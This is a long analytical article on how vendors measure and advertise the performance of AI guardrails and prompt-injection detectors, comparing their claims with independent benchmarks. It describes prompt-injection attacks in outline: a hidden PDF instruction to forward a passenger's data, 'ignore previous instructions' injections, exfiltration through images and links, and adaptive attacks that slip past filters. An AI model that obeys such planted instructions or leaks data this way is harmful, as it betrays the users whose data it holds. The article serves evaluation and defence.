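An and colleagues' product made ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives it a soundness of 99.4%. A product that approved nothing would score 100%, and they acknowledge that abstaining raises the score. Their product approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and about one in 18 of its 179 approvals was wrong. Its accuracy over all decisions was 42.4%, while a program that approved everything would have scored 67%.

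None of this matches the claim of "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in its ordinary sense. Amazon may have meant a different test, and "up to" would allow for a much easier one. But if the 99% is the soundness figure, "accuracy" is the wrong word for it.

Detecting correct answers is also a different task from detecting false ones, although Amazon moves from one to the other within a sentence. Of the 1,510 answers the product did not approve, 962 were correct, so a buyer who treated every unapproved answer as a hallucination would be wrong 64% of the time. An and colleagues count answers judged "invalid" together with undecided ones, although "invalid" is a stronger verdict than a lack of approval.

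They defend the low approval rate by arguing that a false approval in a regulated industry is far worse than sending a correct answer to a human for review. The product approved 10 of the wrong answers (1.8%), while a panel of three language models, whose verdict had to be unanimous, approved 30 (5.4%). However, the panel also approved 366 correct answers, more than twice as many as Amazon's product. On this test, its approvals were therefore nearly as reliable as Amazon's proof-backed ones (92.4% were right, compared with 94.4%).

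Translation accounts for much of the remaining error. When An and colleagues used one translation of each answer instead of three, with the same rules and solver, wrong approvals rose from 10 to 27. Correcting the rules by hand also helps. For the Ryanair policy, several hours of work cut wrong approvals from two to none and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. That test had only 62 answers, 18 of them wrong, and the team held back about a third of the tests while correcting the rules.

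The solver's feedback can also help fix answers that fail at first. An and colleagues had a language model revise unapproved answers about the policies of six businesses, and after three rounds the share that the product approved had risen from 9% to 46%. Revision also gives bad answers more chances to pass, but in a separate test with 14 questions that could not be answered from the source documents, the product eventually approved a revised answer to only one. The rival checkers approved answers to between 9 and 14 of them.

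### Hard limits on what an assistant can do

A hard limit is a restriction that ordinary software enforces regardless of what the model writes. It does not depend on judging the text, unlike a learned detector such as a classifier, which can misjudge it.

Suppose the travel company gives its booking assistant no permission to send email, and a confirmation PDF contains a hidden instruction to forward the passenger's details to a stranger. Even if the input filter misses the instruction and the model tries to obey it, the mail system rejects the request. This holds however the attack is worded, provided that the permission system works and nobody changes the setting. The company can truthfully claim that the assistant "cannot send email", but the same evidence does not show that the assistant resists prompt injection.

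The limit does not stop the assistant from misusing the permissions it has. The same PDF might cause it to move the flight to the wrong day or give the traveller false information. Data may also leave by another route. Microsoft (2025) lists "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences, and Cyber Security News gives images and malicious links in a model's output as examples. Microsoft rightly limits the claim to "known" methods, because such a block does not stop methods that nobody has yet identified.

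Somebody also has to set the permissions correctly. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to the access rules of cloud systems. On the hardest part of the task, participants were right 39% of the time without a tool that describes in plain language what the rules allow, and 93% of the time with it. Before relying on a hard limit, a buyer should check that the limit in force is the one the company meant to set.

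A company can forbid fewer actions when its assistant has more to do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C passes on a simple rule for this problem. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that reads emails from strangers should therefore not have access to any tool the company wouldn't give a stranger.

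*Beyond guardrails* (2026), by the software company Red Hat, describes a stricter arrangement with two kinds of agent. An agent without privileges reads the untrusted text and passes on only data of fixed types, and an agent with privileges acts on that data without seeing the text. In the travel example, the privileged agent would receive only a date and a flight number, so a hidden instruction to send email would not reach it, although a false date still would. Red Hat adds that developers have to build such a system anew for each application, and that agents sometimes perform worse because they lack context.

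### The argument that every guardrail must fail

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt (Vassilev, 2025). *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. In a news release that June, NIST called it a mathematical proof that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules.

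The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which established that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it, and first assumes that prompts can be of any length. The proof then runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many prohibited prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
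2. Pick a large number n. Only finitely many computer programs are n bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many prohibited prompts it is true that no program of that length prints them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify this fact for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, and print that prompt.
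4. The search program is itself short, since writing down n takes only about log n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length. It would therefore print a prompt that no short program can print, which is a contradiction.

The checker can therefore never verify such facts, although infinitely many of them are true. Vassilev adds a version for real models, which accept a limited amount of text, and concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy.

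This conclusion goes further than the proof. The checker cannot verify a fact about the length of the programs that print a prompt, but a guardrail only has to determine whether the prompt breaks the policy. The search in step 3 also goes through the prohibited prompts in order of length, which requires a program that can already identify which prompts are prohibited, and such a program would be a perfect filter. The argument does not account for false alarms either. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop every attack with a single rule, but it would be useless. A more useful theorem would be that no guardrail can block all harmful prompts and still let the harmless ones through, but Vassilev does not prove this.

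The practical argument for the same conclusion is stronger. The same words can be innocent or hostile. Vassilev's example is a question about how people break banks' encryption, which a historian, a student or a thief could ask. Nobody can test every text that fits into a modern model's input. The seller of a product that accepts free text and has to remain useful therefore cannot have enough evidence to claim that it blocks every attack.

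Vassilev's conclusion, even if fully correct, does not include a failure rate. It would hold for a filter that missed one attack in a billion and for one that missed half, so a critic cannot use it to show that a particular product is poor, and it does not contradict a vendor who advertises 98% detection. The proof also does not include a method for finding a prompt that works. Vassilev recommends constant searching for new attacks, regular updates and plans to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

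### Official statements on preventing prompt injection

David C reaches a similar view without a theorem, by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form that expects data, such as a name, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never runs data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely, and warns organisations that no product can remove the remaining risk.

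In the NCSC guidance, David C also tells readers to beware of products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for sellers who understand how their products reduce it. Lakera's promise to "prevent" prompt injections is close to the wording he warns about.

The companies that build AI agents largely agree. Microsoft advises customers to "Design systems with the expectation that some attacks will succeed" and to combine probabilistic defences, such as its own detector, with deterministic ones, because none is sufficient alone. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams on the web and wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*. Both companies would gain from being able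 to call the agents they sell safe, which makes these admissions somewhat credible, although the admissions also lower the standard that customers will hold the companies to.

These are expert judgements about how language models work today, and a different design could change them. Red Hat describes a technique called ASIDE, in which the application labels each piece of text as instruction or data and the model represents the two differently internally. This resembles what parameterised queries do for databases. Red Hat considers ASIDE promising but not yet perfect, and each model needs extra training to use it.

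## How a test result becomes an advertised percentage

Sellers cannot prove that a guardrail for free text catches every attack, so they test it and advertise the result. Whoever runs the test makes a series of choices, and most of them can raise or lower the figure without anyone falsifying anything.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026) document these choices in unusual detail in *GATE AI*. They work for the vendor Constellation Network and tested its detector, so their paper is also marketing. They ran the detector on 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets and reported results at two thresholds.

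| Measure | Threshold that flags 1.0% of harmless prompts | Threshold that flags 4.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, all prompts pooled | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| Detection rate, each dataset counted equally | 92.7% | 98.3% |
| Precision, pooled | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| F1, pooled | 97.4% | 98.7% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. A seller could truthfully present any figure in the table, from 92.7% to 99.6%, as a result for this detector.

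### The test inputs and their labels

Detection rates tend to be higher when the attacks are obvious. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen openly available detectors on AgentDojo and τ-bench, two simulations in which an AI agent uses other programs to do office work or customer service. One detector, Prismor, caught 72.2% of the injections in AgentDojo, which openly tell the model to do things like ignore its previous instructions. It caught 15.2% of those in τ-bench, where Liu had hidden less blatant instructions in product names. Each rate was measured at a threshold that let Prismor flag 1% of harmless inputs.

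The choice of harmless inputs matters as much. At its default threshold, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails. On the harmless data that programs return to an agent, it flagged 30.1% in one simulation and 66.9% in the other. A seller who tested on web pages could advertise a false-positive rate of 0.5% for a detector that customers would find unusable for screening the data their agents receive.

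A tester's choice of prompts can also make a detector look worse. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected harmless prompts about security topics from public sources. A detector with an F1 above 98% on its usual test flagged about a third of them. Shire and Kim picked these prompts to provoke false alarms, so a critic should not quote the result as the false-alarm rate in normal use.

Someone then has to label each input. In a manual check of two common benchmarks, *Beyond AUROC* found that the labels did not reliably track actionable harm. It therefore treats its detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught and makes no claim about how much harm a detector prevents.

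Testers also have to decide what counts as a flag. When Waibl and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge prompts, a separate safety system run by its developer, Anthropic, sometimes cut the answer off. The model's false-positive rate on harmless prompts in the jailbreak tests is 14.4% if these interruptions count as flags and 3.5% if they don't.

The mix of inputs affects precision and F1. Goehausen and Sousa's baseline figures imply that about 73% of their prompts were attacks. On that mix, a program that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 84.4%, which makes an F1 of 97.4% look less impressive. The 99.6% precision also depends on attacks outnumbering harmless prompts by almost three to one.

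A product can do well on a small test by luck. Several products in Waibl and colleagues' benchmark flagged none of 300 harmless prompts, but the researchers point out that this result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%. By the same formula, a tester would need about 1,900 harmless prompts with no false alarms to rule out a rate above 0.2%.

### Similar inputs in training

A detector usually does better on inputs like those it was trained on. Developers try to allow for this with cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Goehausen and Sousa's main results come from this procedure. It keeps each test prompt out of training, but the training data still includes other prompts from the same dataset.

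*When Benchmarks Lie*, whose author works for the security vendor Zenity, measures how much a detector's score rises when its test prompts come from the same datasets as its training prompts. The study trained detectors on 18 datasets and scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt. AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when detectors were tested on a dataset left out of training. A likely reason for the gap is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, so a detector can learn that anything resembling one company's emails is harmless without learning much about attacks.

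Goehausen and Sousa ran the same kind of check on their own detector. For each dataset, they trained the detector on the others and tested it on the one left out. They report that it did far worse than average on ILION-Bench, whose prompts have an unusual role-playing structure. They also concede that several public datasets are "almost certainly" in the pretraining data of any modern detector, including theirs.

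A detector's score can still be inflated after exact copies of its training data are removed from the test. Liu found that the training data for PIGuard, a free detector, included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a public test with injections in emails, tables and answers about code. When Liu tested PIGuard only on BIPIA attacks that were missing from its training data, it caught 95.1% of them. On AgentDojo, it caught 2.1% of the injections. The false-positive rate was 1% on both tests.

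The wording of an attack seems to matter less than the kind of text around it. PIGuard's training data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short stand-alone prompts. Inside product data, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. A vendor can therefore truthfully say it never trained on the test attacks and still have a score that will not carry over to a customer's system.

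Buyers often cannot check whether a product's training and test data overlap. Galileo's *prompt injection*, a page of product documentation, reports 87% detection accuracy for the company's model and 89.6% accuracy on a related classification task that used public datasets. It says that Galileo trained the model on its own data "augmented with public datasets", but does not name those datasets. If Galileo trained and tested the model on the same public datasets, the figures are too high.

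Test items can favour a product if a related model wrote them. In Waibl and colleagues' first run, a small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of harmful prompts and won by a wide margin. The researchers became suspicious because an uncensored Mistral model had written 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts. They had an unrelated model reword those 380, and the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other product's score changed much. It caught roughly 33 fewer prompts, equivalent to nearly one in eleven of those reworded.

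Waibl and colleagues attribute the drop to a "fingerprint", statistical regularities in a model's writing that a related model can pick up. They infer this from one model, though the stability of the other scores supports it. The same data may contain a second case. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped choose which machine-written prompts went into the test, and as a detector it caught 77.4% of those and 57.8% of the rest. Waibl and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it picked prompts that are easy for Claude models to catch. A vendor that generates its test attacks with the model its detector is built on runs the same risk.

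### Setting the threshold, once or for every dataset

The threshold can change a result more than anything else. When Liu set PIGuard's threshold to hold false alarms to 1%, it caught 2.1% of AgentDojo's injections. At its default threshold, it caught nearly three-quarters of them but also flagged 20% of harmless inputs.

Goehausen and Sousa used a single threshold across all 16 datasets for their main results. They chose the one with the highest F1 that flagged no more than 1% of harmless prompts, a limit they set because users start to ignore alarms above roughly that rate. The looser threshold would catch 3.5 more of every 100 attacks but also wrongly flag 3.2 more of every 100 harmless prompts.

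A buyer learns little from a detector's raw threshold value. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times, changing only the random starting point, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 on a scale from 0 to 1. The false-positive rate is the useful figure, and an AUC cannot replace it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that the models that ranked prompts best overall were not always the best at low false-positive rates.

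A tester will get better scores by choosing a threshold for each dataset than by using a single threshold for all of them. On BIPIA, Goehausen and Sousa's detector had an F1 of 80.2% at the single threshold, 7.8 points behind the best rival. With a threshold chosen for that dataset, it reached 91.9% and moved 3.9 points ahead. A customer cannot do the same, because real messages do not arrive sorted by dataset.

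Goehausen and Sousa moved their detector's threshold for a fair reason, to compare detectors at equal false-positive rates. They took the rate published for a rival, adjusted their threshold to match it, and compared the scores. On a dataset from the company deepset, Lakera's product had flagged 0.7% of harmless prompts. Matching that rate lowered their detector's F1 from 90.8% to 88.7%, still above Lakera's 82.3%.

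They admit that this method is biased because they choose the matching threshold on the same prompts they then score, which they call "double-dipping". This makes the resulting F1 slightly too high. To compensate, they calculate a margin of error and call the result a tie if the rival's score falls within it. They say their main results are free of this bias because they set the threshold on separate data, but elsewhere they describe choosing the 1% threshold on the same predictions that the main results summarise. These two descriptions conflict, though the effect is probably tiny with a single threshold and 12,111 prompts.

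The larger problem is the paper's choice of comparisons. Its abstract says that false-positive rates were matched for every external comparison, but only two of the seven comparisons with Lakera are true matches. For three others, nobody had published a rate for Lakera, so the paper assumes 1%. The last two datasets contain only harmless prompts, so there was nothing to match.

For other rivals, Goehausen and Sousa print a matched comparison only if moving the threshold improves their own score. Under this rule, they skipped the strongest rival on the deepset data, which scored 88.0%, and used Vigil, which scored 61.5%. The table therefore shows a matched lead of 30.2 points. They disclose the rule in a long note below the table, but a reader who sees only the table will be misled.

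### Where Lakera's 0.1–0.2% comes from

Goehausen and Sousa also try to explain the false-positive rate of "as low as 0.1-0.2%" that Lakera, a competitor, advertised in autumn 2025. By their account, Lakera measured it on an internal test called the Challenging Moderation Benchmark, after tuning the model for each customer. They conclude that a new customer would not get this rate and that it was not measured by an outsider on public data.

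Lakera's post supports only part of this. Lakera credits the low rate to tuning on "customer-specific data", but does not connect the 0.1–0.2% with the Challenging Moderation Benchmark. The post mentions that benchmark in a different passage, about a new model for offensive content in many languages, which had 60% fewer false positives on that test. Lakera says that for this release it measured against "representative workloads across industries", which it doesn't identify.

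The figure therefore does depend on tuning, as Goehausen and Sousa say, but they are wrong about the test. The more important gap for a buyer is that the post gives no detection rate for the tuned models. Lakera's tuning adjusts "flagging criteria to reduce noise", which usually means more misses.

### Averaging and picking the result to publish

A developer can calculate a detector's overall detection rate by pooling all prompts, which gives larger datasets more weight, or by averaging the rates for each dataset, which gives a dataset with 125 prompts the same weight as one with 1,000. Goehausen and Sousa's detection rate is 95.4% by the first method and 92.7% by the second, which means their detector does worse on some of the smaller datasets. Both methods are valid, and they report both results.

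An average can also hide a weakness when some of the test data is easy. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, accuracy on a dataset was between 1 and 25 points lower when the detector had not trained on that dataset. The overall gap was smaller than the gap on the hard datasets because some collections of harmless prompts were easy whether or not the detector had trained on them.

Finally, somebody decides which result goes at the top. Goehausen and Sousa's summary lists eight first places, three second places and one third place. It leaves out a fourth, a fifth and a seventh place that appear in their table.

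The same pressure applies to rankings that vendors publish. Waibl and colleagues note that the vendor Guardrails AI runs an index of 24 products in which its own rank first in most categories. This could occur without manipulation, because a vendor's idea of what counts as an attack shapes both its product and its test.

### Updates to the underlying model

Even a carefully measured rate can become out of date. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its text. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold.

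In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, after an update that turned a raw Mistral model into one that follows instructions. The probe's detection rate also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, so a seller who published only the detection rate could have presented the update as an improvement. After another Mistral update, the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

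The probes still ranked attacks above harmless prompts about as well as before, and AUC never changed by more than 0.006, but the scores as a whole had shifted. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same, but more harmless prompts end up above the threshold. A vendor that checked only AUC after an update would have missed this shift.

Shire and Kim built these probes themselves and make no claims about commercial products. Eight of the ten increases came from a first group of nine comparisons, most of which involved turning a raw model into an instruction-following one. That is a bigger change than a routine update, although the two groups differed in other ways too. Switching chatbots would not affect a guardrail that reads only text, but its vendor may update the guardrail's own model, as AWS and Check Point do.

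Resetting the threshold is an easy repair. Shire and Kim did this using harmless prompts they had kept from before the update, and in the first group the false-positive rate returned to within about 2% of its target. The detection rate may not recover, so a vendor has to measure it again. In the worst case, it was 71.3% before the update and 62.6% after the reset.

### Who controls the buyer's trial

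A buyer who distrusts the advertised figure can ask for a trial, but Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* argues that vendors shape trials too. Some vendors supply the test attacks, which are often well known and easy to catch. Others point to independent benchmarks that they know well enough to have prepared for. Customers can write their own attacks, but many lack the expertise and ask the vendor for help. Mindgard calls the result "marking your own homework" and compares it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

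Mindgard sells security testing, and its main advice is to hire independent testers. It also provides less evidence than it asks of vendors. It reports that customers found large gaps between claimed and actual detection, and that it has not yet seen a guardrail it could not bypass, but it names no products and gives no rates. Its account of how trials work is still plausible, and Liu's results support its warning about benchmarks.

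The counterargument is that public benchmarks and product trials are the only common yardsticks many buyers have. A firm with no security researchers can read a benchmark table for free. Hired testers cost money, and if two teams attack two products with different methods, their results are not comparable. Mindgard itself accepts that every form of evaluation involves trade-offs. *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, by the vendor Lakera, says that developers have overfitted to all public benchmarks and that 99% accuracy on one does not make an effective defence. Lakera created its own benchmark in response.

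A trial can be useful even if the vendor designed the procedure. Lakera's *Confusion Matrix Benchmark* supplies the test script, and the trial agreement limits the number of requests per month, but the customer picks and labels the prompts.

Such a trial is better suited to measuring false alarms than detection, because any company has harmless messages of its own to run through the product. In Liu's study, detectors that raised many false alarms in one agent simulation generally did so in the other, while detection rankings carried over poorly. A buyer without security expertise can therefore get a usable false-positive rate from a trial, but the detection rate is less trustworthy.

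### The minimum facts behind a percentage

A buyer cannot interpret an advertised rate without knowing at least the following:

- whether it is a share of attacks, of alarms or of all verdicts
- where the test inputs came from, how many were attacks and how many harmless, and what counted as an attack
- the false-positive rate at the same threshold, or the detection rate if the seller advertises false alarms
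- how the tester chose the threshold, whether it changed between datasets, and whether customers get the same one
- whether the detector trained on data from the same sources
- how the tester combined the results, if there was more than one dataset
- which version the tester ran, and when

Goehausen and Sousa's paper gives enough detail for an advertisement to state most of this: "In May 2026, our detector caught 95.4% of about 8,850 attacks and flagged 1.0% of about 3,260 harmless prompts. The test prompts came from 16 public datasets, and we trained the detector on other prompts from the same datasets. We used one threshold for all the datasets and chose it using these test results. The version we sell has had further training and may perform differently."

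## Independent measurements set against the claims

Few vendors describe their tests in that much detail, so a buyer who wants to check a claim has to look for outside measurements. The broadest is BELLS-O, which Waibl and colleagues published in June 2026 and have since revised. It covers 33 guardrails and general-purpose models from 17 developers. No member of the team works for a guardrail vendor. They did the work in a research training programme with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris, and with a grant from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

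For content moderation, the team used 1,400 requests and 1,300 request-answer pairs, with 300 harmless items in each set. The jailbreak tests used 19,049 prompts from four collections, including 1,945 harmless ones. The prompt-injection tests used 2,228 prompts from two collections, including 1,766 harmless ones. The team repeated the content-moderation tests five times and ran the others once. Every rate in their rankings has a 95% interval, whose width depends mostly on the number of test prompts because repeated runs hardly differed.

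One collection in the jailbreak tests contributes 8,233 attacks, but all are variations on ten requests. Because the attacks overlap, the researchers estimate that they carry about as much information as 155 unrelated ones, and the published intervals account for this.

The table gives detection rates followed by false-positive rates, in percent, for a selection of the systems.

| System | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | Jailbreaks | Prompt injections |
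|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 94.9 / 0.0 | 95.8 / 0.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, general-purpose) | 93.5 / 0.3 | 94.6 / 0.2 | 88.2 / 14.7 | 69.2 / 2.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 93.1 / 0.3 | 91.3 / 0.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lakera Guard (Check Point) | 89.6 / 20.3 | 93.9 / 14.0 | 95.3 / 81.9 | 95.6 / 14.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 70.4 / 2.0 | 82.3 / 2.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
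| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 52.9 / 1.7 | Not reported | Not tested | Not tested |
| PIGuard (free detector) | Not tested | Not tested | 72.7 / 58.5 | 92.1 / 0.3 |

On content moderation, the leading systems caught about 93 to 96% of harmful texts. These were easy cases, because the team had left out anything borderline. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9%, with an interval from 93.4% to 96.1%. The best dedicated guardrails and the best general-purpose models did not differ significantly in detection, but a typical dedicated guardrail answered about five times as fast.

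Qwen3Guard's lead also depends on how its "controversial" verdicts are counted. The model labels texts as safe, unsafe or controversial, and its 94.9% detection rate for harmful requests counts controversial texts as flagged. If they are treated as passed, the rate falls to 82.3%.

Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate on jailbreaks, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless prompts. All five dedicated detectors flagged more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. The averages don't show that 17 of the 19 systems caught fewer than half of the attacks of one type.

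Dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% and flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, while PIGuard caught 92.1% and flagged only 0.3%. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to them because the researchers had asked these models about harm, and many injections in one of the two collections contain no very harmful request.

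PIGuard's result does not hold for AI agents, which BELLS-O does not cover. In Liu's simulated office tasks, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Why Lakera's false-positive rates differ so much

Lakera and Check Point have advertised false-positive rates between 0.01% and 0.5%, but Waibl and colleagues measured rates between 14.0% and 81.9%. Several differences between the tests and the claims explain part of this gap.

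The highest figure, 81.9%, arises mainly because BELLS-O labels a harmless question in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless, while Check Point built its detector to flag such wrappers. If every wrapped prompt counts as an attack, 81.9% is the detection rate, and the product missed 18% of these attacks.

The 81.9% is also an average over three collections of very different quality. In one, all 836 harmless prompts are built around the same sentence, and Lakera Guard flagged 95.9% of them. In the researchers' own collection, which starts from 100 different harmless requests, it flagged 53.6%. Few honest customers write prompts like these, so neither figure predicts how often the product would wrongly flag theirs.

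The 20.3% flag rate on ordinary requests (interval 16.2% to 25.2%) is harder to explain away, because these 300 prompts had no wrapper and the researchers chose them to be plainly harmless. None of the other 23 systems flagged more than 2.3% of the same prompts.

The setting probably accounts for much of this. The team ran Lakera Guard with its default policy, which according to Check Point's manual is L4, the strictest level. A customer who chose a more lenient level would see fewer false alarms and presumably catch fewer attacks.

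Results on the deepset collection of prompt injections fit this explanation. In BELLS-O, Lakera Guard caught 91.6% of the attacks in this collection and flagged 16.0% of the harmless prompts. Goehausen and Sousa used a Lakera result for deepset data with 0.7% false positives and an F1 of 82.3%, which implies a detection rate of about 71% if the mix of prompts was the same. The product can apparently reach a low false-positive rate or a high detection rate on these prompts, but it did not reach both together in either result.

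Benchmark prompts also differ from customer traffic. The BELLS-O prompts cover deliberately varied topics, whereas Lakera attributes its 0.01% to "production", where most messages may be short, repetitive and easy to classify. But the benchmark result of 20.3% is about 2,000 times Lakera's figure, and a buyer cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the traffic without knowing whose traffic Lakera counted, at which level, and how it established that a flag was wrong. A customer who keeps the default settings should plan for a rate closer to the benchmark result until a trial on the customer's own messages shows otherwise.

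Lakera Guard's detection rate for harmful answers was 7.8 percentage points higher in the revised study than in a run about six months earlier. The rate for ThinkGuard, a model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, rose by 9.5 points. Changes in the test setup can evidently move a score that much, so Lakera Guard's gain may not reflect an improved product.

### The 2025 version of the benchmark

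BELLS-O replaced an earlier study, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025). Mariaccia worked on both, so BELLS-O is not an independent check on the earlier study. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* compared five specialised products with six general-purpose models and found that simply asking a leading general-purpose model whether a request was harmful worked better overall than any of the products.

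The main results table seems to have two columns swapped. It lists Lakera's detection rate as 77.8% in general and 66.5% for jailbreaks (the "adversarial" column). But in a second table, which covers direct harmful requests in eleven categories, Lakera's average is 66.5%. For the other four specialised products, the average direct-request rate also matches the "adversarial" column to within about half a point. Lakera therefore probably caught 66.5% of direct harmful requests and 77.8% of jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 10.1%.

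With the columns corrected, Protect AI's LLM Guard caught about 80% of jailbreaks but almost none of the direct harmful requests. A jailbreak detector isn't meant to flag harmful questions asked plainly, but Mariaccia and colleagues tested all products on both tasks because they regard misuse detection as one general ability. The near-zero figure is irrelevant to a claim to detect jailbreaks, though a company that buys such a product as its only defence needs to know about the gap.

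BELLS-O ran most specialised systems only on the task each was built for. It also added newer dedicated guardrails, the best of which matched general-purpose models on content moderation. The 2025 study therefore does not prove that current commercial guardrails barely work, because it tested older products, partly on tasks they weren't built for.

### Filters from the large cloud providers

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms, which it does not name. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own protection for AI systems and would gain if customers thought the built-in filters were inadequate. The team finished testing before March 10, 2025, using the same language model on every platform, with every safety filter switched on and set to its strictest level.

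| Platform | Attacks blocked by the input filter (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 114 (92%) | 131 (13.1%) |

The third platform blocked two more attacks than the second but raised 125 more false alarms. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were triggered by mathematics questions. A difference of two attacks is too small to establish that the third platform detects more, so the second platform was clearly the better choice on this test.

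The output filters caught at most two harmful answers on any platform. Unit 42 points out that the model often refused the request, which left the filter nothing to catch, but it also reports that some harmful answers got past the filters. A low count of blocked answers is therefore weak evidence of how good an output filter is unless the tester also counts the harmful answers that reached it.

The team chose the attacks from a public set of 300 because human reviewers had confirmed that they had worked before, which made them harder than average in one respect. That makes the 91% and 92% fairly creditable, and Unit 42 deserves credit for publishing results this good for a competitor. The anonymity limits the results' use, because nobody can compare them with a named company's advertising. Palo Alto Networks has since bought Protect AI, whose LLM Guard caught about 63% of jailbreaks in BELLS-O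 and flagged about half of the harmless prompts. The buyer of a rival product therefore has no reason to assume it would do better.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report results for Amazon and Microsoft by name in *POLY-GUARD*. They collected more than 150 policy documents, such as social network rules, employee codes of conduct and financial regulations. They then used language models to write over 100,000 texts in pairs, with one text breaking a rule and the other covering the same subject without breaking any. Two of the researchers work for Virtue AI, a guardrail vendor that helped fund the study, although its products are not among the 19 they tested.

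| Subject of the texts | Amazon's miss rate | Microsoft's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 20.3% | 98.2% |
| Finance | 47.0% | 100% |
| Social media, community forums | 50.1% | 89.3% |
| Education | 56.1% | 98.2% |
| Law | 66.9% | 99.7% |
| Social media, private messages | 72.1% | 87.3% |

The false-positive rates can be estimated from the F1 scores. If half of the texts are harmless, F1 = 2d / (1 + d + f), where d is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Amazon's filter had an F1 of 64.1% in finance and 80.2% in cybersecurity, which would mean it flagged roughly 12% and 19% of the harmless texts, respectively. These estimates are rough because averaging F1 over smaller categories would distort them. The method does not work for Microsoft's filter because its detection rates are too close to zero.

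BELLS-O, by Waibl and colleagues, reports that Microsoft's filter detected 90% or more of hate speech, sexual content and self-harm prompts, but only 7% for cyberattacks and 13% for privacy violations. Those rates come from a single run with 100 prompts per category, but the gap is too wide to be chance. The filter evidently covers a few kinds of offensive or dangerous content. These do not include insider trading or forged evidence, so the 100% miss rate in finance confirms only that such content is outside the filter's scope. The product's name, "Content Safety", could still mislead a bank that did not look up the categories.

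Amazon's result is harder to attribute to scope alone, because its filter caught between a quarter and four-fifths of the harmful texts in every subject. Kang and colleagues wrote the harmless text in each pair to resemble the harmful one, which makes their test harder than most. They also found that guardrails generally miss harmful texts more often than they flag harmless ones. Across all products, precision on social-media texts averaged 70% and the detection rate 48%. That pattern would suit vendors whose customers complain about false alarms but don't notice missed attacks.

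The same team then altered harmful texts that the five strongest models had all caught, aiming to get them past the models. The share that got through ranged from 20% for the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard to 93% for one version of IBM's Granite Guardian. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences. Their developers had reported most of them as nearly unbeatable, but most failed against attackers who adapted.

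### One model with opposite errors

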